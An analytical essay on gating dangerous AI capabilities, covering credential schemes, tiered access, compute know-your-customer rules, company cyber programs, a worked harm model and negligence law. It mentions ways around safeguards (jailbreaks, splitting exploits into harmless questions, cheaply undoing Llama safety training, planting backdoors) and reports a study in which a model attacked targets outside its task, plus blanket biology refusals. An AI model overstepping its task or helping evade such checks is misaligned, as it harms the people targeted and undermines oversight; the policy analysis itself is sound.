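For a provider, the lag is roughly how long access checks can keep a new skill from people who would fail them. Defenders need to be using the model during that time, so slow approval shortens their lead. Some organisations spent two months lobbying to get Mythos Preview, which would have used up half of a four-month lead, or more than a quarter of a seven-month one.

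A gate should therefore also have a review date. Once an open model can do a task, the provider of a closed model could move that task to a lower tier or open it to everyone. OpenAI's plan to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users would be a step in this direction. The provider should decide task by task, though, because an open model that finds flaws as well as last winter's closed models may still fail partway through a long attack. Keeping criminals on a hosted service also has some value, because the provider can see what they do, but most of those who know they would be watched will presumably download an open model instead.

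AISI's estimate covers only cybersecurity, so a provider can't use it to decide when to relax access checks for biology. A delay of a few months is probably also less useful in biology, because a software company can use that time to find and patch its flaws, while a new vaccine or treatment usually takes much longer to develop.

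## Research proposals for matching checks to capabilities

As long as a capability is available only on a provider's own servers, the provider can decide who uses it. Researchers were studying how to make that decision years before OpenAI or Anthropic had a verified-access program. *Structured access* (2022) gives the example of a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who wants the model for diagnosis, which would leave the model's medical knowledge intact for everyone else.

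Later proposals specify in more detail which requests should trigger which checks. They differ mainly in what they measure: the content of an answer, the type of access, the power of a whole system or the amount of computing a customer rents.

### A credential for each kind of knowledge

Wybitul wants providers to refuse ambiguous requests by default and answer them only for people who hold the credential required for that kind of knowledge. Under his proposal, basic biology needs no check, a moderate category such as protocols for CRISPR (a method of editing genes) needs proof of identity, and viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.

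Existing safety rules mostly rank whole organisms, so experts would have to rate the individual skills involved. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, requires knowing how to obtain it, cultivate it, purify it and run the equipment. The experts would rate each skill by how often it serves harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

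For the moderate category, a provider could use a commercial identity service, which Wybitul expects to cost less than $2 per user. For the highest category, it could rely on certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens, so it wouldn't have to assess virologists itself.

Suppose a vaccine researcher with such a certificate asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. As the model starts to answer, the system finds the certificate on her account and lets the answer through. A user without a certificate who asks the same question gets a message naming the required credential. If the category is unclear, the provider can log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before releasing it.

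The system also has to detect restricted knowledge. A provider could train a separate model for each set of credentials, so that the public version has no advanced virology to leak, but it might then have to maintain dozens of models. Classifiers are more practical, and companies already use them. However, a small, fast classifier may not be able to interpret everything the main model can write, and attackers can exploit the difference.

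Wybitul suggests building the detector into the model. The provider first removes the restricted knowledge from a model, then trains a new model to imitate it. During this training, examples about virology change only a small, separate part of the new model, called an *expert module*. The virology module must be active for the model to answer the question about antibodies. Software outside the model detects when the module is active and checks the user's credentials. An attacker who keeps the module switched off to avoid the check also loses access to the virology knowledge.

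Wybitul calls this method "entirely theoretical". It would work only if the knowledge stayed inside the module. The antibody question is a hard test of this because much of the answer is ordinary immunology. If the rest of the model can produce the answer, the module stays off and nobody checks the user.

### Does this solve the dilemma?

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* presents a high-level proposal and a first step, which is less than its title claims. Its argument is strongest for legitimate users whom models now refuse. If a provider asks for a credential only where it would otherwise have refused, no user is worse off and some get an answer. The safety of this approach depends on the check. Wybitul assumes that providers can make it strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers, but a $2 identity check mainly creates a record for investigators.

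Stopping attackers who split up a dangerous question is more burdensome, because the provider must ask for credentials before answering questions it now answers without them. To estimate the burden, Wybitul imagines a crude system that checks everyone who asks about pathogens. He searched the topic labels of a million Claude conversations for terms such as "virus" and "genom", and the matching topics made up 0.85 per cent of the total. He thinks providers would probably accept this rate, since one existing classifier system wrongly refuses about 0.5 per cent of queries.

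The burden behind that average falls unevenly, because most people never ask about pathogens, while a virologist may ask about little else. The conversations also came only from Claude's free and Pro accounts, so they exclude laboratories that use the API. Anthropic later took a similar approach, but without offering a credential, when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It narrowed the block within about two months.

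The biosafety certificate is also an imperfect test. A computational biologist who designs vaccines on a laptop may never have needed one. Wybitul recognises that some countries may not issue an equivalent, and suggests that providers approve people there manually in the meantime. A dishonest scientist in a high-security laboratory, however, would have both the certificate and the skill to misuse the answer.

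Wybitul also concedes that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work requires. A provider would then have to either check every student who needs those pieces or leave the pieces available to attackers. His scheme also creates records linking people's real names to sensitive questions, which makes a leak more damaging.

### Google DeepMind's two policies

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how a developer could restrict dangerous abilities. The developer first tests whether a model has such an ability. If it does, the developer writes one policy on acceptable uses and another on acceptable users.

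Under the use-case policy, an applicant submits a statement of intended use, much as scientists at many universities submit plans for dual-use research to a review body. The developer then monitors whether the applicant's requests fit the statement. If, for example, a vaccine laboratory's usage suddenly multiplies or its account changes hands, the developer reviews the laboratory again. As an extra precaution for fine-tuning, the customer might have to give its data to the developer's staff, who would train the model and test it.

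Shah and colleagues also draw a lesson from banks, which must report cash-like transactions above $10,000. Customers began splitting transactions to stay below that threshold, so the US made splitting them for this purpose a crime. An AI developer could similarly penalise attempts to evade its monitoring, even if it can't show that the user obtained anything dangerous.

The user policy covers identity and trustworthiness. The developer could ask for a government ID, search news reports and lists of known terrorists, and review the applicant's past requests. But a new customer has no past requests, and a virologist may have a poor record only because classifiers kept flagging her ordinary work.

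A request must pass both policies, so a respected virologist could be refused help with a project outside the permitted uses, and an unknown user could be refused help with a permitted one.

The paper offers two ways to apply these decisions. Everyone could use the same model and need permission only when a request draws on the dangerous ability. This gives more people the better model but requires detecting the dangerous requests. Alternatively, the public could get a model without that ability, while approved users reach the full model through a separate, secured connection. This requires removing an ability from a model, which Shah and colleagues admit "has so far remained elusive technically". They don't choose between the two options, and they leave each developer to decide how strict its review should be.

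### Access for outside evaluators

Some users, such as outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, may need to inspect or change its weights as well as see its answers. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) proposes that developers assess the type of access and the type of user together, and be especially careful with downloadable weights because nobody can take them back.

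*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) applies this approach to evaluators of closed models. The RUSI study, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access would help someone cause each type of harm. The table shows part of the matrix.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Access that outlasts permission |
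|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the right to change a model, including by fine-tuning it, the riskiest type of access overall. An evaluator with that right could remove safeguards or plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Microsoft lets ordinary Azure customers fine-tune some models, but this carries less risk because those models are older and a customer's changes stay in the customer's own copy.

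In Hurel and colleagues' proposal, the type of access triggers checks on the evaluator's staff and security, including how it stores its results. They also recommend login credentials that expire automatically and contracts that require evaluators to report dangerous discoveries within a fixed number of hours.

The matrix doesn't specify how much vetting a "high" rating calls for, or whether an evaluator with excellent security should face fewer conditions. The paper describes the ratings as "merely indicative" and proposes refining them with data from real evaluations. It also warns that a developer could give evaluators so little access that they miss a serious danger. There is no agreement yet on how much access is adequate.

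### Tiers for whole systems

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts AI systems into three tiers, with stricter customer checks at higher tiers. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited systems that people can use anonymously or whose weights they can download. Tier 2 is for research and development. Its weaker systems may also be open, but users of its stronger ones may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring. Tier 3 contains systems at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations may use, for approved purposes.

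Four scales determine the tier: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the system's field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Each gives a number from 1 to 3, and the highest one counts:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

For example, a moderately capable system that can work for long periods and act on its own authority could score 2 for capability but 3 for autonomy, which would put it in Tier 3. A developer can't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching aid, because the declared use can't lower the model's capability score.

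Taking the highest score is cautious, but it can produce odd results. A small program that schedules aircraft maintenance would be in Tier 3 because it operates in aviation, even if it could do little harm. The scheme would also deny a frontier model to individuals who only want to translate menus. Wybitul's scheme would let them use it and would check only users who asked for restricted knowledge.

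A second formula, X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), limits how widely anyone may offer a system. X runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous downloads for all). B falls with greater capability, autonomy or possible consequences, and rises as a developer demonstrates more safety. The paper gives no values for B, so two regulators could apply the formula faithfully and reach different decisions.

Those regulators would be national AI safety institutes or an international standards body, since the scheme takes the decision away from developers. It keeps Tier 3 weights off the internet because users can cheaply undo a developer's safety training. The paper cites researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. It concedes that weights will still leak, that some developers will publish them anyway, and that restricting access concentrates power.

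### Checks triggered by computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring cloud companies to identify customers whose rented computing passed a threshold, measured in total calculations. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which most developers rent from cloud companies. Egan and Heim wanted governments to learn about dangerous models while developers were still training them.

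Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate a customer's total computing use without looking at what the customer is doing. For customers above the threshold, they would keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could then require them to refuse service. Egan and Heim preferred this to a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would cost US cloud companies business and push China to build its own capacity. Cloud companies can also cut off a customer at any time, while governments can't recall exported chips.

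A customer could evade the threshold by splitting the work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to cooperate. The government would also need to adjust the threshold as developers learned to train equally good models with less computing. Egan and Heim left out the computing needed to run a finished model. The threshold would also miss attacks like the $200 one on Llama, because altering a downloaded model takes far too little computing to trigger a check meant for frontier training.

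In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a related rule for US cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, based on a 2021 executive order about malicious hacking. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule would also have carried out parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify customers' identities regardless of usage, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme required checks only after heavy use. A separate part of the rule concerned foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

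The proposal didn't specify how large such a model had to be. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical parameters later. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks but urged the government to delay the AI monitoring until allies adopted similar rules. Otherwise, customers could presumably move to a foreign cloud company.

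Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025, still lists the rule as proposed. No final version seems to have followed.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. A general identity check might have revealed it sooner. Egan and Heim's scheme would have done so only if the university had rented enough computing power to pass the threshold.

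### What companies have tried

OpenAI and Anthropic already use several of these ideas, though usually in a simpler form.

| Idea | Closest thing in use | What remains on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for restricted knowledge | Cyber programs in which approval changes what the safeguards block | A separate outside credential for each category of knowledge |
| Expert modules that reveal restricted knowledge | None in the access programs of OpenAI or Anthropic | The whole method, as Wybitul describes it |
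| A use-case policy and a user policy | OpenAI's biology program, which examines both the research and the organisation | A public model that lacks the dangerous ability |
| The Access–Risk Matrix | Individual controls, such as security keys and short-lived credentials | A common standard for evaluators' access |
| MAIAM's tiers | Daybreak Blue and Red, which OpenAI runs itself | Tiers that a regulator assigns and supervises |
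| Identity checks above a computing threshold | None under US federal rules, as far as is known | The threshold and the duties attached to it |

The resemblance doesn't prove that the companies took these ideas from the papers. OpenAI introduced Organization Verification in April 2025, a month before Wybitul's paper appeared.

The companies have mostly adopted the parts that needed no new science, such as document checks, classifiers and application forms. Removing a dangerous ability from the public model is harder, as OpenAI's mild attempt with gpt-oss suggests. Roland and colleagues have worked on modular pretraining as another way to control access. Until one of these methods works, someone with a jailbreak can still use restricted skills without any credential.

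## How the designs compare

Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, controls access to its strongest cyber models with background checks and contracts. In September 2026 it launched the Fairwind Program, which gives selected defenders those models before anyone else. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) says the program gives priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose software millions of people depend on. Google already had more than 650 partners when Flynn wrote.

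Four weeks later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, and released it first through Fairwind. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that the partners and Google's internal teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails. Paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers would get access next. Google was still adjusting the guardrails based on early testers' feedback, so the first users also help Google decide what to block for everyone else.

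Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and "record of ethical operations". A partner in the program may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. It must track how they use the model, and it may not share or sell access. Google permits dual-use tasks such as reverse engineering and simulated attacks, but only for defence and academic research. These published terms cover Google's cyber models in general, and Google may have added others for Argon.

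Every organisation that wants the restricted models must undergo the background check, so the trigger is capability-based. Google then chooses partners partly by how much society depends on them, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Google Cloud customers without access to the restricted models can still use CodeMender, Google's tool for fixing code, with publicly available models.

### The cases in one table

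The table compares Google's program with the other cases. The last column gives a reported failure or, where nobody has reported one, any known gap.

| Case | Trigger | Check | Grant | Absolute prohibitions | Ability to revoke | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks under FATF rules | Customer, country, product or transaction; one can be enough | Source of wealth, purpose, senior approval | Account or payment service | Dealing with shell banks | Authorities can freeze money if they find it in time | In Thailand, stolen money can leave the system within minutes |
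| OpenAI's Daybreak | Request for reduced safeguards or a cyber model | Identity or business verification; security key for individuals | Reduced safeguards; cyber models for Red | Data theft, unauthorised testing | Yes, OpenAI runs the model | A verification fault cost some Blue users their access |
| Anthropic's cyber program | Level of cyber work requested | Identity or business verification, then proof of skill and security | Reduced safeguards on the same models | Mass destruction, extortion and others | Yes, Anthropic runs the model | One member of the first version says it wrote him ransomware |
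| Google's Fairwind | Request for restricted cyber models | Background check on the organisation | Cyber models; Argon without cyber guardrails | Sharing, resale, work outside defence and research | Presumably, through Google's cloud | None known |
| US directive of 12 June | Foreign nationality and two named models | Export licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None beyond the licence rule | Yes, and it took effect at once | Anthropic couldn't identify foreigners, so everyone lost access |
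| DNA synthesis | Sequence matches a database | Legitimate customer, plausible use | Physical DNA | Supplying people on government lists | None after delivery | Gap: some laboratories can use suppliers that don't screen |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Any fine-tuning job | Tests of the data and the finished model | Customised model | Too much content in banned categories | Yes, the host can shut the model down | Harmless data can weaken refusals |
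| Open weights | None for users; the release itself | The developer's own tests beforehand | Weights | Licence terms | None | Researchers undid one model's safety training for under $200 |

The choice of trigger doesn't affect whether a provider can undo a mistake. A DNA company that ships to the wrong buyer can't get the parcel back, however well it chose which orders to examine.

The failures in the last column are poor evidence of how much harm each design lets through. Several of those in the AI rows concern identity or eligibility, but this doesn't show that customer checks are the weak part, because the failures that become public are often the ones that lock out honest users, who complain on forums. The table wouldn't include a criminal who quietly used an approved account or one who tricked an ordinary model into writing an exploit. A calculation can't supply evidence of that harm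 either, but it can show which facts would settle the question.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 10,000 honest customers and 10 malicious ones. Besides its ordinary services, it offers one dangerous capability, such as writing working exploits. All 10 malicious customers and 500 of the honest ones want access to it. Each malicious customer who gets access does 100 units of harm, so the total without checks is 1,000 units. The provider's check stops 80 per cent of the malicious customers who go through it and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the honest ones.

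Under a customer-based design, the provider checks anyone whose profile looks suspicious, whatever they ask for. Suppose 10 per cent of honest customers look suspicious, perhaps because their firm is new, and half of the malicious ones do. The provider then checks 1,000 honest customers and five malicious ones. It wrongly refuses 50 honest customers and stops four malicious ones. The fifth gets through, as do the five who didn't look suspicious, leaving 600 units of harm.

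Under a capability-based design, the provider checks everyone who wants the dangerous grant and nobody else, which takes 510 checks. It wrongly refuses 25 honest people and stops eight of the ten malicious ones, and the other two do 200 units of harm.

A combined design covers the same 510 people but gives those with suspicious profiles a deeper check, which stops 95 per cent of the malicious applicants who face it. Five malicious people face the deeper check, and an average of 0.25 get through. The other five face the ordinary check, and one gets through. That leaves 125 units.

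| Design | Checks | Honest people wrongly refused | Units of harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Customer-based | 1,005 | 50 | 600 |
| Capability-based | 510 | 25 | 200 |
| Combined | 510, about 55 of them deeper | 25, or more if the deeper check makes more mistakes | 125 |

The customer-based design does badly mainly because the provider never checks half of the malicious customers. Even a perfect check would leave 500 units under this design, compared with none under the capability-based design. A provider that relies on customer profiles would therefore gain more from improving how it identifies suspicious customers than from checking them more thoroughly.

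The refusals are less clear-cut than they look in the table. If people who want the dangerous grant are no more likely than others to look suspicious, only two or three of the 50 wanted it. What the other 47 or so lose depends on what the provider does when someone fails the check. If it closes their accounts, they lose a harmless service for no good reason, but if it withholds only the dangerous grant, they lose nothing they wanted. In the second case, the customer-based design denies fewer honest people something they asked for than the capability-based design, although it still puts 1,005 people through a check.

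Most of the people refused under either design are honest, because so few customers are malicious. Honest customers make up 25 of the 33 refusals under the capability-based design and 50 of the 54 under the customer-based one. A provider therefore shouldn't treat a failed check as proof of bad intent, or pass the customer's name to other companies as if it were. It also has good reason to offer an appeal, which OpenAI's support staff say they can't do for Daybreak.

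The deeper check in the combined design prevents another 75 units of harm. If it wrongly refuses 20 per cent of the honest people who face it, instead of 5 per cent, seven or eight more honest people are refused. The deeper check then prevents about 10 units of harm for each of them, compared with 32 units for each honest person the ordinary check refused. Deeper checks may still be worthwhile, especially if 100 units represents something terrible.

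### Dangerous capabilities without a label

The capability-based design works only if the provider has labelled the right grants as dangerous. Let m be the share of malicious users who can do the same harm through a grant without that label, for example by fine-tuning an ordinary model or splitting an exploit into harmless-looking questions. Nobody checks these users, so they do 1,000m units of harm. The rest face the check and do 200(1 − m). Together:

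harm = 1,000m + 200(1 − m) = 200 + 800m

The customer-based design checks suspicious profiles and doesn't depend on the label, so it still leaves 600 units. The two designs are equal when half of the malicious users can get around the label (m = 0.5), and the customer-based design does better when more than half can.

That break-even point depends on how well the profiles identify malicious customers. Let s be the share of malicious customers who look suspicious, which was one half above. The customer-based design then leaves 1,000 − 800s units, and the two designs are equal when m + s = 1. If profiles picked out 80 per cent of malicious customers, the capability-based design would no longer be better once 20 per cent of all malicious customers could avoid the label.

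Both shares change as attackers adapt. Attackers look for unlabelled routes, which raises m, and a criminal who learns that new firms attract questions may buy an old one, which lowers s. A provider that can't estimate either share could check people who meet either condition, much as banks do. With the ordinary check throughout, that would leave 200 + 400m units, because half of the users who avoid the label still look suspicious. At m = 0.5 it leaves 400 units, while the two simpler designs each leave 600. But it requires about 1,460 checks and causes about 73 wrongful refusals, nearly three times as many of each as the capability-based design.

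It's hard to say how large m is in practice. Jailbreak tests like those on Fable 5 can show that a way around the label exists, but not how many malicious users would find it. A provider could roughly estimate m by reviewing confirmed cases of misuse and recording which grant each one involved, though this would miss any misuse the provider never noticed. If the estimate were high, it would often make sense to correct the label, for instance by including fine-tuning, before adding checks on people who look odd.

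The argument for checks also weakens if the capability becomes available elsewhere. Suppose nine in ten malicious customers can download an open-weight model that does the job equally well, so they do the same harm under either design. The capability-based design now prevents 80 units of harm instead of 800, and the customer-based design prevents 40 instead of 400. The capability-based design still prevents more harm, but the provider makes 510 checks and wrongly refuses 25 people for very little benefit.

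Open models are only months behind on many cyber tasks, so labels need regular review, but the newest models can still do things that older ones can't. Help Net Security reports Google's claim that the security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, and that earlier frontier models had missed it. Google didn't name the software. If the claim is right, defenders with early access to Argon could find a flaw that attackers with older models might have missed.

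Hurel, writing for RUSI, has a related objection. She thinks the attention given to closed frontier models distracts from the skill and tools of the people using them, and from basic defences such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. An expert with an older model may well be more dangerous than a beginner with Argon. The worked example leaves out this difference because it assigns every malicious customer the same 100 units. If a few skilled attackers could do most of the harm, a check's average success rate would matter less than its success rate against those attackers, who are also the most likely to have a convincing profile.

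### Stolen, shared and second accounts

A provider can check an account's owner and still serve someone who has stolen the account. Suppose a share t of the malicious customers steal accounts. Under the capability-based design, they use accounts approved for the dangerous grant, and the total harm is 200 + 800t. Under the customer-based design, they use accounts that don't look suspicious, and the total harm is 600 + 400t. Account theft therefore adds more harm under the capability-based design, but that design's total is still lower unless every malicious customer steals an account.

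The capability-based design also leaves fewer accounts worth stealing. In the example, 475 honest customers hold the dangerous grant after the capability-based check. Under the customer-based design, the grant is open to everyone the provider hasn't refused, nearly 10,000 people. A provider can reasonably ask 475 people to buy security keys and put up with awkward logins, but it would be much harder to ask that of 10,000 people, most of whom want the AI for everyday tasks such as translating menus.

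OpenAI's rules for individual Daybreak users show how awkward those logins can be. The security key must store its secret so that nobody can copy it or back it up, and must send OpenAI signed information about its model when the user registers it. Two keys made by TrustKey are currently ineligible. A user who has lost their usual ways of signing in can start recovering the account with a saved recovery key but must then wait 48 hours, which presumably gives the real owner time to notice if a thief made the request.

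Companies also have to control how their own staff use the access. Google DeepMind requires Fairwind partners to have each user log in individually. Anthropic doesn't let a company attach its cyber access to the default workspace in Claude Console, so employees who can use only that workspace don't get reduced safeguards by accident. Neither measure stops an approved user from deliberately running a request for someone who isn't approved.

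A user may open a new account after a provider closes the first. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), one lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI deactivated the account, but the user, who is the alleged shooter in a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, opened a second one. The company says it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

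Closing an account is a purely customer-based measure, and it does little if the same person can sign up again with another email address. An identity check on every new user might have linked the two accounts, but it would have meant collecting documents from everyone who uses an ordinary chatbot. A capability-based trigger would have been no better, since the user had ordinary access that no provider would label dangerous. The classifier did detect something, but OpenAI then had difficulty deciding what to do about the person.

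### Privacy and excluded countries

In the worked example, the capability-based design roughly halves the number of people who have to prove who they are, but the records it creates are more sensitive. A list of the 510 people who want exploit-writing tools, with their employers and copies of their passports, would be much more useful to a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang than a list of 1,005 people with slightly odd profiles.

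Privacy concerns also extend to what people write once they have access. The conversations that Anthropic retains from its cyber program may describe unpatched flaws in the systems of a security firm's clients. Retention is easier to defend than a passport check, because records of an account's activity are one of the few ways to notice that someone has stolen or lent the account. OpenAI lets projects without data retention use GPT-6 Cyber if they first set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

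Providers could reduce the first problem by collecting less information about applicants. If an outside body confirmed that an applicant held a testing certificate, the provider might need only a yes or no and some way to trace the person after an incident. The outside body would then hold the sensitive list, so this helps only if that body protects the list better than the provider would.

These numbers make excluding a whole country harder to defend. Suppose a tenth of the honest people who want the dangerous grant live in a country where the provider doesn't offer it. The provider then turns away 50 honest people without checking them, twice as many as the capability-based check wrongly refuses. If malicious customers are just as likely to live there, the exclusion also keeps out one of the ten malicious customers. The check would have had an 80% chance of stopping that person anyway,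 so the exclusion prevents only 20 more units of harm on average.

The figures improve if the malicious customers are concentrated in the excluded countries. If half of them live there and can't hide their location, the rule prevents another 100 units. However, state-backed groups often can hide their location.

Governments may respond to exclusion by finding other suppliers. In her RUSI article, written after the June nationality order, Hurel points to the European Commission's plans for technological sovereignty and to a British coalition, including the arms company BAE Systems, that wants to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. She also notes that Huawei markets DeepSeek's open-weight models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

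Sometimes a provider withholds access because it can't reliably verify documents from a particular country, which is a better reason than suspicion. It can still limit what it withholds. OpenAI tells people who can't get Daybreak in their region that they can still use ChatGPT. That would satisfy most customers but not security researchers, the people Daybreak is for. A provider could approve some researchers by hand through a university or a national cyber agency, though this would be slow and favour people with good connections.

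### Honest customers and unsafe models

A model can be unsafe even when the customer is honest. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulations, with its cyber safeguards off, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task.

Honest customers matter here because there are so many of them. In the worked example, 475 honest customers and two malicious ones hold the dangerous grant after the capability-based check. If each honest customer had a 1 per cent chance that the model would do 100 units of harm on its own, that would add 475 units of expected harm, more than twice the harm from the malicious customers. The 1 per cent is invented, like the other figures, but no check on customers would reduce this risk, since these customers would pass.

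The provider has to control the model itself, for example by isolating it from other systems and monitoring its actions. OpenAI says its protections for Astra cover harmful cyber actions caused by misuse or misalignment, where the model pursues something its users and developers didn't intend. Help Net Security reports that Google's monitors track Argon's reasoning and actions, and stop the model when needed. These measures matter most for approved customers, because the provider has switched off some other safeguards for them.

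### What negligence law would ask

If a customer uses a model to hurt someone, the victim may sue the provider for negligence. Under American law, the victim can frame such a claim in two ways, which correspond roughly to the two kinds of trigger.

*Negligent entrustment* is about the recipient. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. Nothing is wrong with the car, but the owner should have seen that this driver was likely to hurt somebody. Under Section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a supplier may be liable for physical harm if it "knows or has reason to know" that the recipient is likely to use the thing in an unreasonably dangerous way because of youth, inexperience or something else.

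The rule fits hosted AI awkwardly. It covers a *chattel*, or movable property, and a court might not treat a remote model's answers as one. A drive containing the model's weights would be a closer match. The rule also concerns physical harm, so a company that only lost money to hackers would probably need a different claim.

"Reason to know" is also a demanding test. The supplier must already have information from which a reasonable person would draw the conclusion, and it has no duty to look for more. A suspicious profile would rarely be enough. In the worked example, only five of the 1,005 people with suspicious profiles are malicious, so the provider would have little basis for thinking that any one of them was likely to do harm. An applicant who wrote that he wanted to shut down a hospital would be more likely to meet the test. On its own, the rule gives providers a slightly perverse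 incentive to ask few questions, since a provider that never checks its customers learns little that a plaintiff could use against it.

Ordinary negligence removes much of that incentive, because a court can also ask whether the provider should have checked. The answer depends on how likely the harm was, how grave it would be, and how much trouble the precaution would have caused. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

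B < P × L

The size of the possible loss (L) depends largely on the capability. For a model that can only translate menus, L is tiny and the provider needn't identify its customers. For a model that can break into a well-defended network, L may be large enough to justify a costly check on every applicant, even if the probability of harm (P) is small for each one. A court that reasoned this way would consider the capability being granted as well as the customer.

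With the invented numbers, the capability-based trigger prevents 800 units of harm with 510 checks, while the customer-based trigger prevents 400 with 1,005. A provider that used only the customer-based trigger would struggle to defend that choice, unless it had evidence that m was high. A victim who sued would still have to show that the provider owed them a duty and that the missing check led to the harm. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for someone else's crime.

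It is unclear whether any court has applied either rule to AI access tiers. The nearest cases concern chatbots that almost anyone could use. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Florida let several claims against Character Technologies go ahead, including one for wrongful death. The case is about how the company designed its chatbots and marketed them to minors, and the ruling did not decide whether the company was liable. In March 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) noted that courts still had to decide whether existing law was enough to hold technology companies liable when their models contribute to violence.

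OpenAI faces suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In November 2026, the company also asked the court to dismiss several amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

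The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits more directly raise the question of what the company knew, because OpenAI had already flagged the user and closed an account. According to NPR, the plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but others in the company overruled them. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of the decision and has argued that the first seven cases would be better heard in British Columbia. In September 2026 it filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

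Both groups of suits concern people who used ChatGPT, and neither involves a customer who passed a check and received a restricted grant. So even a final judgment might not settle whether a provider can defend itself by showing that the customer passed a check.
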